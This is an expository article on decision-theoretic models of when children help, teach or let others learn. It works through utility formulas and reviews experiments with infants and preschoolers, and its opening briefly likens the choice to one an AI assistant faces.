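# When children help, teach or let others learn: decision models and what they imply for AI assistants

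## The three options and the idea of utility

A child who sees a friend fail to tie a shoe can tie it for the friend, show how to tie the knot, or let the friend keep trying. Each option takes effort from someone and benefits the friend, though some of the benefit may come only later, when nobody is around to help. Psychologists and cognitive scientists model this choice using decision theory, the study of how people choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what will happen. An AI assistant faces a similar choice when someone brings it a problem, since it can give the answer, explain a method or hold back.

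The friend with the shoe is the *learner*, and the child deciding what to do is the *helper*. *Doing the task* means completing it for the learner, which includes giving an answer outright. The friend gets outside within a minute but learns nothing about tying knots. *Teaching* means giving information or a method that lets the learner succeed alone. It takes longer, the friend has to listen and then try, and the first try may fail, but a friend who learns the method can tie shoes from then on. *Stepping back* means leaving the learner to explore or keep trying without intervention. The friend could easily end up with a trailing lace today, but gets some practice and might discover a way to tie the knot without being taught.

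### Reward minus cost

To compare options this different, the models put them on a single scale. The *utility* of an outcome is its reward minus the cost of reaching it:

$$U = R - C$$

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the calculation with a cartoon circle that can approach either a triangle or a square. The triangle is worth 5 to the circle and costs 3 to reach, so its utility is 2. The square is worth 1 and costs 2 to reach, so its utility is −1. The circle will probably head for the triangle. If the triangle were not there, the circle should stay where it is, because the square costs more to reach than it is worth.

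Shoes are harder than triangles because an attempt can fail. *Expected utility* is utility averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a tied shoe is worth 10 to the friend and that every attempt costs 4 in effort, whether or not it works. Success then has a utility of 6 and failure a utility of −4. If the friend has a 30% chance of managing alone, the expected utility of trying is

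$$0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times (-4) = -1$$

Suppose teaching raises the friend's chance of success to 80%, but listening takes 1 more from today's utility. The friend can then expect a utility of 3 today. If the child simply ties the shoe, the friend gets the full 10 minus 1 for sitting still, which is 9. On later mornings, when the friend is alone, a friend who has learned the method can expect 4 each time, and one who only practised, and whose chance rose to 50%, can expect 1. A friend whose shoe the child tied would still expect −1 from trying, so is better off not trying, which counts as 0.

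| Option | Learner's expected utility today | Each later morning, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 9 | 0 |
| Teaching | 3 | 4 |
| Stepping back | −1 | 1 |

Going by today's column alone, the child should tie the shoe. When two more mornings are included, teaching scores higher, 11 to 9. So counting the learner's later independence can change which option is best, even when the costs and rewards stay the same.

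Stepping back scores so poorly here partly because the table counts effort only as a loss. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, point out that an action can also be rewarding in itself. If the friend gets 5 points of pleasure from working the knot out unaided, stepping back is worth 4 today, more than teaching.

If trying alone has an expected utility of −1, the friend is presumably trying because they are too optimistic. Someone who puts the chance of success at 60% expects a utility of 2 and keeps going. A central part of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' account is that people act on the costs and rewards they expect, which may differ considerably from the true ones. Four-year-olds seem to understand this. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said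 "yuck". Asked which puppet had never seen these fruits before, the children picked the one that said "yuck". A helper who has tied a hundred shoes may likewise have a better idea of the friend's chances than the friend does.

### Reading another person's costs and rewards

To fill in a table like this for somebody else, a child has to work out what that person wants and finds hard. Bridgers (2020) argues in *Social reasoning in action* that wanting to help is not enough, because the helper has to solve a problem for another person in a way that fits that person's goals, knowledge and physical abilities.

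The *naive utility calculus* is a theory of how children do the reading. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people, from infancy, interpret others' actions as attempts to maximise reward minus cost. Someone who knows a person's costs and rewards can use the idea to predict what the person will do. Someone who sees only the action can run it backwards, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid R, C)\, P(R, C)$$

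The left side is the probability of a given pair of reward and cost after the observer has seen action *A*. It is proportional to how likely the action would be if that pair were true, multiplied by how plausible the pair was to begin with. A friend who has tried to tie the same lace six times must want it tied. Giving up is more ambiguous. A friend who abandons a hard knot may still have wanted the shoe on quite badly, since even a large reward can be smaller than a high cost. But a friend who won't even press down a Velcro strap probably doesn't care whether the shoe is on.

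Liu and colleagues tested the backward inference on 80 ten-month-olds. The infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach one target but refuse a medium one, then jump a medium barrier to reach another target but refuse a high one. Next the character stood between the two targets with nothing in the way. When it went to the target it had worked less hard for, the infants looked for 27.0 seconds on average, against 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants had apparently expected the character to prefer the target it had worked harder for. The three experiments were small, with 24 to 32 infants each, but the effect appeared in all of them, with barriers, then ramps, then gaps in the floor. That makes it hard to explain by any one visual feature, such as height. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants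 think of effort as something the character feels or only as something like physical work.

Slightly older children apply the same reasoning to helping. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another start it only after several tries. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers judged the less skilled puppet nicer, which had an excuse because helping would have taken it more effort.

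### Taking on another person's utility

In these models, a child helps because the learner's utility becomes part of the child's own. Without that, the child could understand the learner's situation perfectly and still have no wish to help. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, describe the adult idea of helping as gaining a reward by raising another person's utility, either by reducing the cost of what that person is trying to do or by increasing its reward. Their review leaves out helping by giving information. *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach* extends the idea to teaching, with a model of a child who picks the lesson that maximises someone else's utility.

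Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, wrote the helper's side as a formula. In the terms used here it reads

$$U_{\text{helper}} = \rho \, E[U_{\text{learner}}] - C_{\text{helper}}$$

where $E[U_{\text{learner}}]$ is the learner's expected utility, $C_{\text{helper}}$ is what the helper's own action costs, and $\rho$ (rho) is how much the helper cares about the learner relative to those costs. A positive $\rho$ makes a helper and a negative one makes somebody who gets in the way.

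In the shoe example, doing the task is worth 9 to the friend over three mornings and teaching is worth 11. Suppose the child's effort counts as 1 for tying the shoe and 4 for teaching. With $\rho = 1$, doing the task scores 9 − 1 = 8 and teaching scores 11 − 4 = 7, so the child ties the shoe. Teaching scores higher only when $\rho$ is above 1.5. A child can therefore care about the friend, see correctly that teaching would serve the friend better, and still do the task because teaching is more work.

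Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 20 adults and no children. The adults watched 96 short clips of two figures in a maze and judged whether the larger one was after a flower, after a tree, helping the smaller one or hindering it. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.83, while a rival model built only on visual cues such as distance and movement reached 0.77. The overall gap is narrow, but the two models diverged more on the social goals. The experiment tested only how adults recognise help, so it does not show how children or adults decide whether to give it.

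The psychologist Lindsey Powell has developed the idea for children under the name *adopted utility calculus*. Yang and Liberman's *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping* summarises it as the view that valuing another person's goals is central to being that person's friend. $\rho$ would then be specific to a pair of people, and knowing a child's $\rho$ for a friend would help little in predicting the same child's $\rho$ for a stranger.

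Infants seem to see it roughly that way. In *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues showed 14- and 15-month-olds one character pushing a struggling climber up a hill and another pushing the climber back down. Later the infants looked longer when the hinderer cleared a wall out of the same climber's path than when the helper did. When the character in need was a newcomer, looking times did not differ. The lack of a difference among 52 infants would be weak evidence by itself, but the contrast between the two experiments was also statistically significant. In *Children's Reasoning About Empathy and Social Relationships*, Smith-Flores, Bonamy and Powell (2023) found that children aged four to seven expect a person's good fortune to please a friend and displease a rival.

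Adopting someone's utility is different from obeying them. The standard demonstration is a 2013 experiment by Martin and Olson, which Yang and Liberman recount. An adult who wanted a drink of water asked three-year-olds for a particular cup without knowing that it was broken, and the children handed over an intact one instead. When either cup would have served the adult's purpose, they were willing to give the broken one as asked. Psychologists call it *paternalistic helping* when a helper overrides a request to serve the goal behind it.

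Yang and Liberman asked whether children expect this of other people. They told 3- to 12-year-olds about a character who unknowingly asks someone for a cup with a hole in it. When the character wanted the cup for water, 48 of 71 children predicted that the other person would hand over an intact cup instead. When the character wanted it to hold a ball too big for the hole, only 31 of 74 did. In a second study, which used the water story, the children's predictions depended on the relationship between the two characters. Most expected an enemy to hand over the broken cup as asked (75 of 120), and most expected a classmate to give the intact one (77 of 129). The results for friends fit Powell's account less well. If friendship consists in adopting the other's goals, children should have been most likely to expect the intact cup from a friend, yet 64 of 110 did, which does not differ reliably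 from chance. Yang and Liberman suggest that children may have been unsure which of a friend's goals to put first, getting a drink or getting the cup the friend liked.

The shoe example involves that uncertainty. If the friend says "just do it for me", tying the shoe fulfils the request. It also serves the friend's goal if that is to get outside, but works against it if the friend has been practising all week to do it alone. The friend may well want both to get outside and to learn to tie the shoe. Children do not reliably put the long-term goal first in such cases. In another experiment that Yang and Liberman describe, children withheld chocolate from someone it would make sick when they could offer fruit snacks instead, but gave the chocolate when the alternative was carrots.

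### Prediction and advice

Utility models don't require a four-year-old to do arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes a modest version of the claim, in which people choose *as if* they attached numbers to outcomes and probabilities and ranked their options by the result. Bolder versions add that the degrees of belief and desire exist in the mind. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present the naive utility calculus as a theory of how people *think* others decide. They say it can be a useful guide to everyday behaviour even if nobody computes fine-grained utilities.

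The models predict that fewer children will teach when teaching is more costly for the helper, and that more will teach when the skill is more useful to the learner. They usually predict proportions, because they assume some noise in choice. In the version that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to $\exp(U/\kappa)$, where a larger $\kappa$ (kappa) means more noise. With $\kappa = 2$ and two options, the better one is chosen about 62% of the time if its utility is 1 point higher and about 95% of the time if it is 6 points higher. A child who sometimes picks the worse option is therefore consistent with the model, but evidence that children ignored costs altogether would count against it.

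Expected utility theory is known to fail in some cases to describe how adults choose. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No assignment of utilities to the three sums is consistent with both choices, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each option. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 participants chose this way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that the theory can fail for economic gambles and still describe everyday actions, such as reaching for food on a high shelf. That is plausible, but then the evidence for each model of helping has to come from experiments on helping.

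A model of this kind can be *descriptive*, meaning it describes the choices people make, or *normative*, meaning it sets a standard for the choices they ought to make. The two are easy to confuse because the same formula can serve as either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents expected utility as a minimal account of rationality, in which people should prefer the option with the highest expected value by their own lights. The account doesn't cover which desires are appropriate, so a child with a $\rho$ of 0.2 who ties the shoe and runs off is rational in this sense.

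The helper's formula is also hard to defend as a standard, because it subtracts one person's cost from another person's utility as though the two were in the same units. The same encyclopedia entry explains why they aren't. Two people can rank three holidays identically, and even accept the same gambles among them, while the holidays range from torment to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their choices alone cannot reveal the difference. A researcher predicting behaviour can manage this problem by choosing whatever $\rho$ fits best. But anyone who wants to say what the child *ought* to do with the shoe has to defend both a value for $\rho$ and a number of later mornings to count, and watching what children do will not settle either.

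## Doing the task for someone: how children weigh costs

The helper's formula compares options whose costs and rewards the child already knows, but a real child has to find the options first. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, divide this into *goal-inference*, working out what the learner is trying to do, and *means-inference*, working out how to help. Means-inference requires the child to find what is going wrong and which action would fix it, then judge whether that action is possible, permissible and worth the effort. A child may see that a friend wants a shoe tied but not that the knot keeps slipping because the first loop is too loose.

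### Finding a way to help

The best-known evidence that toddlers help without being told to is a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. 18-month-olds watched an adult run into trouble with ten small tasks. In six of them, the toddlers did what the adult needed more often than in a control version where the adult had no problem. Bridgers and Gweon were interested in the other four tasks, which didn't show this difference.

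Toddlers readily picked up a marker that the adult had dropped and was reaching for. Yet they rarely or never moved a bottle off a chair when the adult was trying to sit down, although that goal was very clear. Bridgers and Gweon suggest that the toddlers did not know how to help, or weren't sure they could. Before the test, they had practised opening a cabinet and lifting the flap of a box, and they helped in those tasks. They had never cleared a chair, or used the rake needed to reach some blocks in another task. When the adult dropped a cap, the toddlers may have wondered whether they were allowed to touch someone else's things. Bridgers and Gweon offered these explanations after the fact and call them speculative.

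A later experiment by Bridgers, Altman and Gweon kept the goal the same and varied only the cause of the failure. Two- and three-year-olds learned that some toys played music when someone pressed a yellow button, that the red button on the other side did nothing, and that one toy was broken. An adult who knew none of this then pressed a button, got no music and asked for help. The children fetched her a different toy if she had pressed the yellow button, but turned her toy over to show her the yellow button if she had pressed the red one. Some also explained ("This button has no music"), which is a form of teaching.

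Means-inference makes it risky to judge a child's concern for others by how often the child helps. A toddler who stands and watches may have a high $\rho$, the weight a helper gives to the learner's utility, but not know what to do. A child may also understand the goal and still not help. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, confirmed that 14-month-olds register an adult's goal. But they handed over only what the adult was reaching for at that moment, while 24-month-olds could also use what they had seen the adult reach for earlier.

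### Any help or the best help

Under the formula, a child who has found several ways to help picks the one that does the learner the most good for the effort. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12-month-olds expect this of a helper. In its cartoons, a yellow circle took a long way round a wall to reach a strawberry unless a green square opened a door to a short cut. Later the square stood equally far from two doors, one on a short path and one on a longer one. The infants looked for an average of 17.8 seconds when the square opened the short path and 20.8 seconds when it opened the longer one, too small a difference to show that they had expected the better help.

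In a second experiment, the square either cleared the circle's path or moved an obstacle that was nowhere near the path, and infants looked for about 16 seconds in both cases. A third group saw the same introduction, and then the circle either went straight to the strawberry or made a pointless detour. These infants looked much longer at the detour (17.3 seconds against 10.0), so they had evidently understood where the circle was going and that it should go there directly. A failure to follow the cartoon therefore doesn't explain the other results.

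Each experiment had only 24 infants, so Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues calculated how much more probable the data were if infants had no expectation about the helper than if they had one. The ratio was about nine to one for the irrelevant obstacle but only about two to one for the two doors, which is weak evidence that infants had no expectation in that case.

The same team then asked 64 three-year-olds to help someone themselves. Over a video call, each child met a green circle called a kobo that collects apples. A rock landed in front of each of two gaps in a wall, and the experimenter asked which rock the child would move to help. Children chose the rock on the shorter path in 58.7% of answers when the only apple was behind the nearer gap, and in 45.3% when there was an apple behind each gap. Neither figure differs reliably from chance.

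For a strict maximiser this should be an easy choice. Moving either rock costs the child the same, so the helper's own cost drops out of the comparison and any positive $\rho$ favours the shorter path. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an apple is worth 10 to the kobo, the short walk costs 2 and the long walk costs 6, so that the child is choosing between giving the kobo a utility of 8 and a utility of 4. With $\rho = 1$ and a noise level of $\kappa = 2$, the model predicts

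$$P(\text{short path}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8-4)/2}} \approx 0.88$$

Lowering that to 58.7% would take a $\kappa$ above 11, and with that much noise the model would hardly rule out any result. No positive $\rho$ predicts a figure below 50%, though 45.3% could easily have fallen below 50% by chance.

The children did somewhat better at saying who had helped. In these videos two other kobos each moved a rock, and one of them opened a short cut for the green kobo. The children named the right helper in 61.4% of answers when the other kobo's rock had nothing to do with the trip, and in 64.1% when the other kobo put its rock in the way. Both figures are above chance, the first only just. When one rock was irrelevant, 33 of the 64 children first answered "both", and the experimenter had to press them to choose.

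Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds judge helping by the learner's utility, and count an action as helpful if it leaves the learner better off than the learner would be alone. When rocks cover both gaps, moving either one meets this standard, so a child who stops at the first option that meets it will choose more or less at random. Such a child cares about the learner's utility but doesn't try to maximise it. The children apparently did not just equate helping with making success possible, because in the videos with the irrelevant rock, the green kobo could have reached the apple anyway by walking round the wall.

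The poor choices have other possible explanations. Some researchers think that children cannot hold two unrealised possibilities in mind until about age four. Or the children may have imagined themselves standing beside one of the rocks and picked it to avoid walking. The results of the two tasks are also closer than they sound. With one apple, children chose the better rock 58.7% of the time, which counts as a failure, and they named the helper 61.4% of the time, which counts as a success. Most of the gap between the tasks comes from the trial with two apples. The experiment is decent evidence that three-year-olds don't reliably maximise, at least in a cartoon, but weak evidence that they recognise good help better than they give it.

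### Who needs it more

A helper with time for only one person has to decide whom to help as well as how. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, tested whether toddlers care whom a helper picks, in three experiments with 94 16-month-olds. In the first, two red circles pushed boulders up hills of medium slope. Then one circle faced a much steeper hill and the other a gentle one that it could obviously have climbed alone. One helper pushed the circle on the steep hill, and another pushed the circle on the gentle hill. An experimenter held up paper versions of the two helpers and asked "Who do you like?", and 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the one who had helped on the steep hill.

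The toddlers might simply have liked the stronger character. *Not So Innocent* (2015), in which two-year-olds excused the less skilled puppet for refusing to help, also found that toddlers prefer competent characters. Woo and colleagues therefore tested 40 more toddlers online, measuring how long they looked at each character during a 30-second choice. Toddlers who had seen helping looked at the steep-hill helper for 13.8 seconds and at the other helper for 10.7. Toddlers who had seen the same two characters push boulders up the same hills, with nobody to help, showed no reliable preference.

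In the third experiment, both climbers faced the same hill and the same size of boulder, but the 32 toddlers had first seen that one climber was stronger. They looked longer at the helper who chose the weaker climber (14.2 seconds versus 10.5). So by 16 months, toddlers seem to consider how hard a task is for the particular person doing it. For example, a child who is just learning to tie shoes needs more help with the same laces than one who already ties them well.

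These results don't show that toddlers measure how much effort a helper saves. The circle on the steep hill and the weaker climber might never have reached the top alone, so the toddlers may have liked the helper for making success possible. They also showed no sign of expecting helpers to choose the climber in greater need, since they looked equally long during the helping whichever climber received it. The 12-month-olds likewise showed no sign of expecting the most useful help.

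Approving of a helper who picks the needier person is also different from helping that person oneself. Paulus's *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* (2019) gave 101 children the choice. In one of its six tasks, two adults sat at toy xylophones and reached for the same fallen drumstick, but one had a pile of drumsticks close by. Across the tasks, children aged about three and a half helped the needier adult 88 times and the other 62 times. Children aged about one and a half helped the needier adult 30 times and the other 40 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

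Paulus thinks this suggests that early helping comes from a wish to join in with other people, and that concern for their needs develops later. That may be right, but the younger children did nothing in about three-quarters of the trials, so the experiment is weak evidence of their preferences. When the tasks involved a pile of objects, they more often gave to the adult who already had a pile. Paulus mentions that toddlers may just like putting similar things together.

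Preschoolers can at least say who ought to get help. In *Preschoolers consider expected task difficulty to decide what to do* (Bennett-Pierre, Asaba and Gweon, 2018), three- to five-year-olds saw two puppets, one that had to build a tower of 15 blocks and one that had to build a tower of 6. When asked which of them a third puppet should help, 67.8% of the children chose the one with the tall tower. Other children heard that Cookie Monster could get a cookie by building either tower, and only 34.4% of them told him to build the tall one. The answers did not differ detectably by age. If even the three-year-olds could compare two towers that nobody had built yet, it is less likely that children of that age moved the wrong rock for the kobo because they couldn't compare possibilities. But the children could see model towers on the table, which may have made the comparison easier.

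Unlike moving a rock, helping with a tower only shifts the work to the helper. If the helper places half the blocks, the learner saves 7.5 blocks' worth of effort on the tall tower or 3 on the short one, and the helper spends the same amount. With $\rho = 1$, the effort saved and the effort spent cancel, so the formula gives the same value for helping either puppet. It gives a higher value for the tall tower only if $\rho$ is above 1. The children may have been applying a different rule. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues suggest that they wanted the work shared fairly or everything finished sooner. It probably helped that they were assigning the puppet's effort rather than their own.

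### What helping costs the helper

In a 2018 experiment by Jessica Sommerville and colleagues, toddlers were less likely to help when they themselves had to carry a heavy object rather than a light one, though their willingness grew as their motor skills developed. The University of Washington's *Even toddlers weigh risks rewards when making choices* (2018) reports that the choices of 18-month-olds also depended on whether they liked the person. Both the helper's cost and $\rho$ in the formula therefore matter before age two.

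Radovanovic, Solby and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers' Helping Behavior Is Affected by the Effortful Costs Associated With Helping*, extended this beyond weight. They gave 48 Canadian children aged 21 to 36 months four helping tasks, which varied in how hard the child had to lift or push, how many steps the task took and how much thinking it needed. When helping took less effort, the toddlers were more likely to help, readier to do so and more likely to put the other person's needs first. High-effort helping also depended on the child's age and, separately, on how much effort the task took that particular child. Neither predicted low-effort helping. Older toddlers therefore seem to do more high-effort helping for some reason besides finding it easier.

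Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior*, found that direct cost did not affect whether 45 four-year-olds helped an adult. Each child learned to push a pod containing two jellybeans out of a box with the right tool. An adult then came in and tried to get a pod out with her fingers or the wrong tool. Some children had heard that she would keep the jellybeans if she succeeded, but that if she failed, the child could have a turn and keep them. Others had heard that she disliked jellybeans and would give them to the child. A third group heard nothing about who would get them. The adult tried three times, so a child in the first group who always helped gave up six jellybeans.

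| What helping meant for the child | Helped all three times | Average number of times helped |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the jellybeans | 12 of 15 | 2.67 |
| Nothing stated | 13 of 15 | 2.87 |
| Getting the jellybeans | 12 of 15 | 2.47 |

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Radovanovic and colleagues varied effort, while Nielsen and colleagues varied the reward a child would give up by helping. In the second study, pushing a stick through a hole took very little effort in all three groups, and children who had just learned the trick may well have enjoyed showing it off. If the pleasure of helping is worth more to a child than two jellybeans, the formula predicts help in every group, which is roughly what happened.

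Children who stood to gain jellybeans also helped no more than children who stood to lose them. Nearly all the children helped, and each group had only 15, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of losing jellybeans. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a more attractive reward might have changed the result and that the parents' presence may have encouraged helping. They doubt that the children misunderstood what they would lose by helping, since those who lost jellybeans in the first round still helped in the third.

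Having to give something up can deter toddlers from helping, as effort can. In a 2010 experiment that Nielsen and colleagues describe, 18- and 30-month-olds were less willing to give a cold adult their own blanket than to fetch the adult's. Children may find it harder to give up something they already have than jellybeans they have yet to win. The two groups of children also differed in age, and by four many have presumably learned that they are supposed to help a struggling adult.

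In *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis had 628 adults play an online farming game in pairs, in which each player earned money only for vegetables of their own colour. Doubling the energy each step used had no detectable effect on how often players picked up vegetables for their partner. But from one turn to the next, players helped less when the partner's nearest vegetable was further away. People can therefore attend closely to the effort of helping even when a comparison between groups, like the one with the jellybeans, finds no effect. These players were adults, though, and reciprocity also had a large influence on them.

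Helping can also take time, and Liu, Gonzalez and Warneken (2018), in *Worth the wait*, measured how long children will wait to benefit someone else. Thirty-two five-year-olds chose repeatedly between one sticker now and two after a wait of up to 90 seconds, while in view of an attractive toy they could play with only when the game was over. Half were earning stickers for themselves and half for another child. When there was no wait, they chose two stickers about equally often for themselves (94%) and for the other child (91%). As the wait grew, both groups became less willing to wait for the second sticker, but the children earning for someone else gave up sooner.

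The choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve better than a straight line or an exponential one. On such a curve, the value $V$ of a reward $A$ after a delay $D$ is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where a larger $k$ means less patience. The average $k$ was 0.035 for children earning for themselves and 0.058 for those earning for another child. Two stickers later are worth the same as one now when $kD = 1$, so at these averages the longest worthwhile wait was about 40% shorter when the stickers were for somebody else.

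Caring less about the other child would produce that gap if waiting is a cost to the helper, but not if delay only shrinks the value of the stickers, because $\rho$ would then multiply both options and cancel out. With a cost of $c$ per second, waiting is worthwhile when $2\rho - cD > \rho$, that is, when $D < \rho/c$. If $\rho$ is 1 for a child's own stickers, a wait 40% shorter implies a $\rho$ of about 0.6 for another child's. This figure is rough because a constant cost per second implies a straight line, and the curve fitted better. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the children valued the other child's stickers less or minded the waiting more.

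## Choosing what to teach and what to leave for discovery

Teaching takes time too. A child who knows how ten toys work can't explain all ten to a friend who is staying for half an hour, so the friend will work some of them out alone. The psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Hyowon Gweon built a model of how a teacher should choose what to teach. They first tested it on children in *Children consider others’ expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, a 2016 conference paper, and published a journal article on the subject in 2020.

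In most of the helping experiments so far, the child could see what was stopping the learner. Here the learner has not started, so the teacher has to predict how much the learner would enjoy each toy and how hard it would be to figure out. Bridgers's dissertation, *Social reasoning in action*, describes this task as anticipating which goals another person might like but would struggle to achieve.

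### The gain from teaching

Suppose the teacher has time to teach one of two toys, and the learner will then explore the other without instruction. The model selects the lesson that gives the learner the highest total expected utility across both toys. A teacher who considered only the lesson would choose whichever toy was more fun and quicker to explain. Considering the other toy too can change the choice, because the learner may not be able to work it out alone.

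What follows is a simplified reconstruction of the model, not the published equations, and the numbers are invented. Let $R$ be the reward of getting a toy to work, $q$ the chance that the learner would discover how to do it alone, $C$ the cost of exploring and $c$ the cost of sitting through a lesson. If the lesson always succeeds, a learner who has it gets $R - c$, while a learner who explores can expect $qR - C$. The gain from teaching is the difference:

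$$G = (R - c) - (qR - C) = (1 - q)R + C - c$$

The first term is the reward the learner would probably have missed, the second is the effort of exploring that the lesson saves, and the third is the cost of the lesson. Here are two toys that are equally fun, with $R = 10$:

| Toy | $q$ | $C$ | $c$ | Utility with a lesson | Utility from exploring | Gain from teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
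| Hard | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Teaching the hard toy and leaving the easy one gives the learner 9 + 8 = 17, while the reverse gives 9 + 1 = 10. The lesson is worth 9 in both cases, so the difference of 7 comes entirely from the toy the learner explores alone. Teaching adds 9 − 1 = 8 for the hard toy and 9 − 8 = 1 for the easy one, and these gains also differ by 7. The difference in totals equals the difference in gains for any pair of toys, so a teacher with time for one lesson can pick the toy with the larger gain.

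The hard toy's numbers could describe a toy with six buttons that lights up only when the learner presses two particular ones together. A learner who gives up after trying six of the 15 possible pairs has a 40% chance of finding the right one and makes five tries on average. If each try adds 0.6 to $C$, then $C$ averages 3. A more stubborn learner, who keeps trying pairs until one works, is certain to succeed and needs eight tries on average, so $C$ rises to 4.8. The gain from teaching is then 4.8 − 1 = 3.8 instead of 8. Teaching saves the stubborn learner more effort but benefits that learner less overall, because the stubborn learner would have got the reward anyway.

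When discovery is certain ($q = 1$), the gain from teaching is $C - c$, which doesn't depend on reward. The stubborn learner would gain the same 3.8 from the lesson if the toy were ten times as much fun. More generally, each extra point of reward adds $1 - q$ to the gain, which is 0.6 for the hard toy and only 0.1 for the easy one. The formula therefore gives a more specific prediction than "teach whatever is most fun". With everything else in the table unchanged, the easy toy would have to be worth more than 80 to become the better one to teach.

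The formula assumes that the learner will explore whatever the odds. If the chance of finding the right pair were only 20% and exploring still cost 3, exploring would have an expected utility of −1, and a learner who knew this would leave the toy alone. The lesson would then be worth the full $R - c$, or 9. Making such a toy harder would not increase the gain from teaching, but each point of added fun would increase it by one point.

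The teacher's effort matters less here than it did for the towers because, as Bennett-Pierre and colleagues point out, teaching can spare a learner the effort of discovery without taking much effort from the teacher. Suppose the hard toy takes 1 more unit of effort to demonstrate than the easy one. Since the friend gains 7 more units from being taught the hard toy, the child should still teach it as long as $\rho$, the weight the child gives to the friend's utility, is above one-seventh. So a child who picks the wrong toy may care about the friend quite a lot but have misjudged what the friend could manage alone.

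### What the children chose

According to Stanford News' *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find*, Gweon's team first found that children generally find orbs that glow in different colours more interesting than toys that play music. The team varied each toy's difficulty by changing the number of buttons and the combination that made it work. Children aged five to seven then explored a pair of toys on their own. An experimenter told them that a friend would later need help learning to play with the toys, and asked which one they wanted to teach.

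In six conditions, the two toys differed in how interesting they were, how hard they were to learn, or both. The children's choices were consistent with the model across the conditions. They gave priority to teaching the harder toy and the more interesting one. The learner has to deal with both toys, so a lesson on the harder one removes more of the difficulty. This fits Stanford News's description of the children's choices as minimising the difficulty of learning.

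*Professor Hyowon Gweon on ‘Curious, Cooperative and Communicative’*, Kane's report of a 2022 lecture, describes one pair of toys. The first was a simple box with one button that played music. The second had several buttons and, when the child worked it correctly, lit up and spun, which children liked a lot. More children chose to teach the second toy. That pair alone is weak evidence for the model, because the second toy was both harder and more exciting, so children who considered only difficulty or only excitement would also have chosen it.

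Pairs that differ in only one respect are more useful, since they can show that fun and difficulty each matter, but they can't show how children combine the two. A child who gave each toy one point for being more fun and one for being harder would agree with the formula on every such pair. Unlike this points system, the formula predicts that fun should count for less when the learner is likely to find it anyway. Suppose one toy is worth 10 and the other 15. If both are as hard as the hard toy in the table, their gains are 8 and 11, and with the noise level used earlier ($\kappa = 2$) about 82% of children should teach the more fun one. If both are as easy as the easy toy, the gains are 1 and 1.5, and the figure falls to about 56%, whereas the points system predicts no change.

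In Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon's 2020 article, children could go by the learner's utility or their own, depending on whom the choice was for. This is evidence that they weren't just naming the toy they liked best.

The possibility that some of the children wanted to show off is harder to rule out. Kane describes an experiment in which a woman named Anne watched children fail twice to make a red toy play music. Some children then succeeded while Anne was still there, and others only after she had left. While she was away, all of them failed twice with a green toy and then succeeded. When the experimenter asked which toy they would like to show Anne when she returned, children were more likely to pick the red one if she had missed their success with it. They were evidently considering how the demonstration would affect Anne's opinion of them. In *Look, I can do it!* (2018), Asaba and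 Gweon of the Stanford Social Learning Lab go further, reporting that young children give up chances to teach in order to show their own competence.

Children who want to impress someone might choose a hard toy over an easy one, or a toy that glows, and the model predicts the same choices. This motive was probably weaker in the teaching experiments, where nobody had seen the child fail and the friend was due to arrive later.

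Children may also be drawn to the bigger task for reasons unrelated to the learner. In the tower experiment by Bennett-Pierre and colleagues, 18 of the children who decided which puppet should get help could not correctly say which tower was harder to build. The main result excludes their answers, but the published percentages imply that 13 of the 18 chose the puppet with the tall tower. If they thought the tall tower was easier, they should have chosen the other puppet. Eighteen children are too few to be conclusive, but children could be drawn to a toy covered in buttons in the same way.

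According to Kane, Gweon concludes from the results that a society must balance what learners can discover for themselves against what is better taught if it is to pass on its knowledge effectively. Gweon suggests that people could find this balance by reasoning about utility. This fits the formula, which assigns a small gain to teaching anything that most people would easily rediscover. The experiments show that children can make one such choice between two toys in front of them, but they offer little support for the much larger claim that generations of such choices explain which knowledge survives.

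### Judging what a learner will find hard

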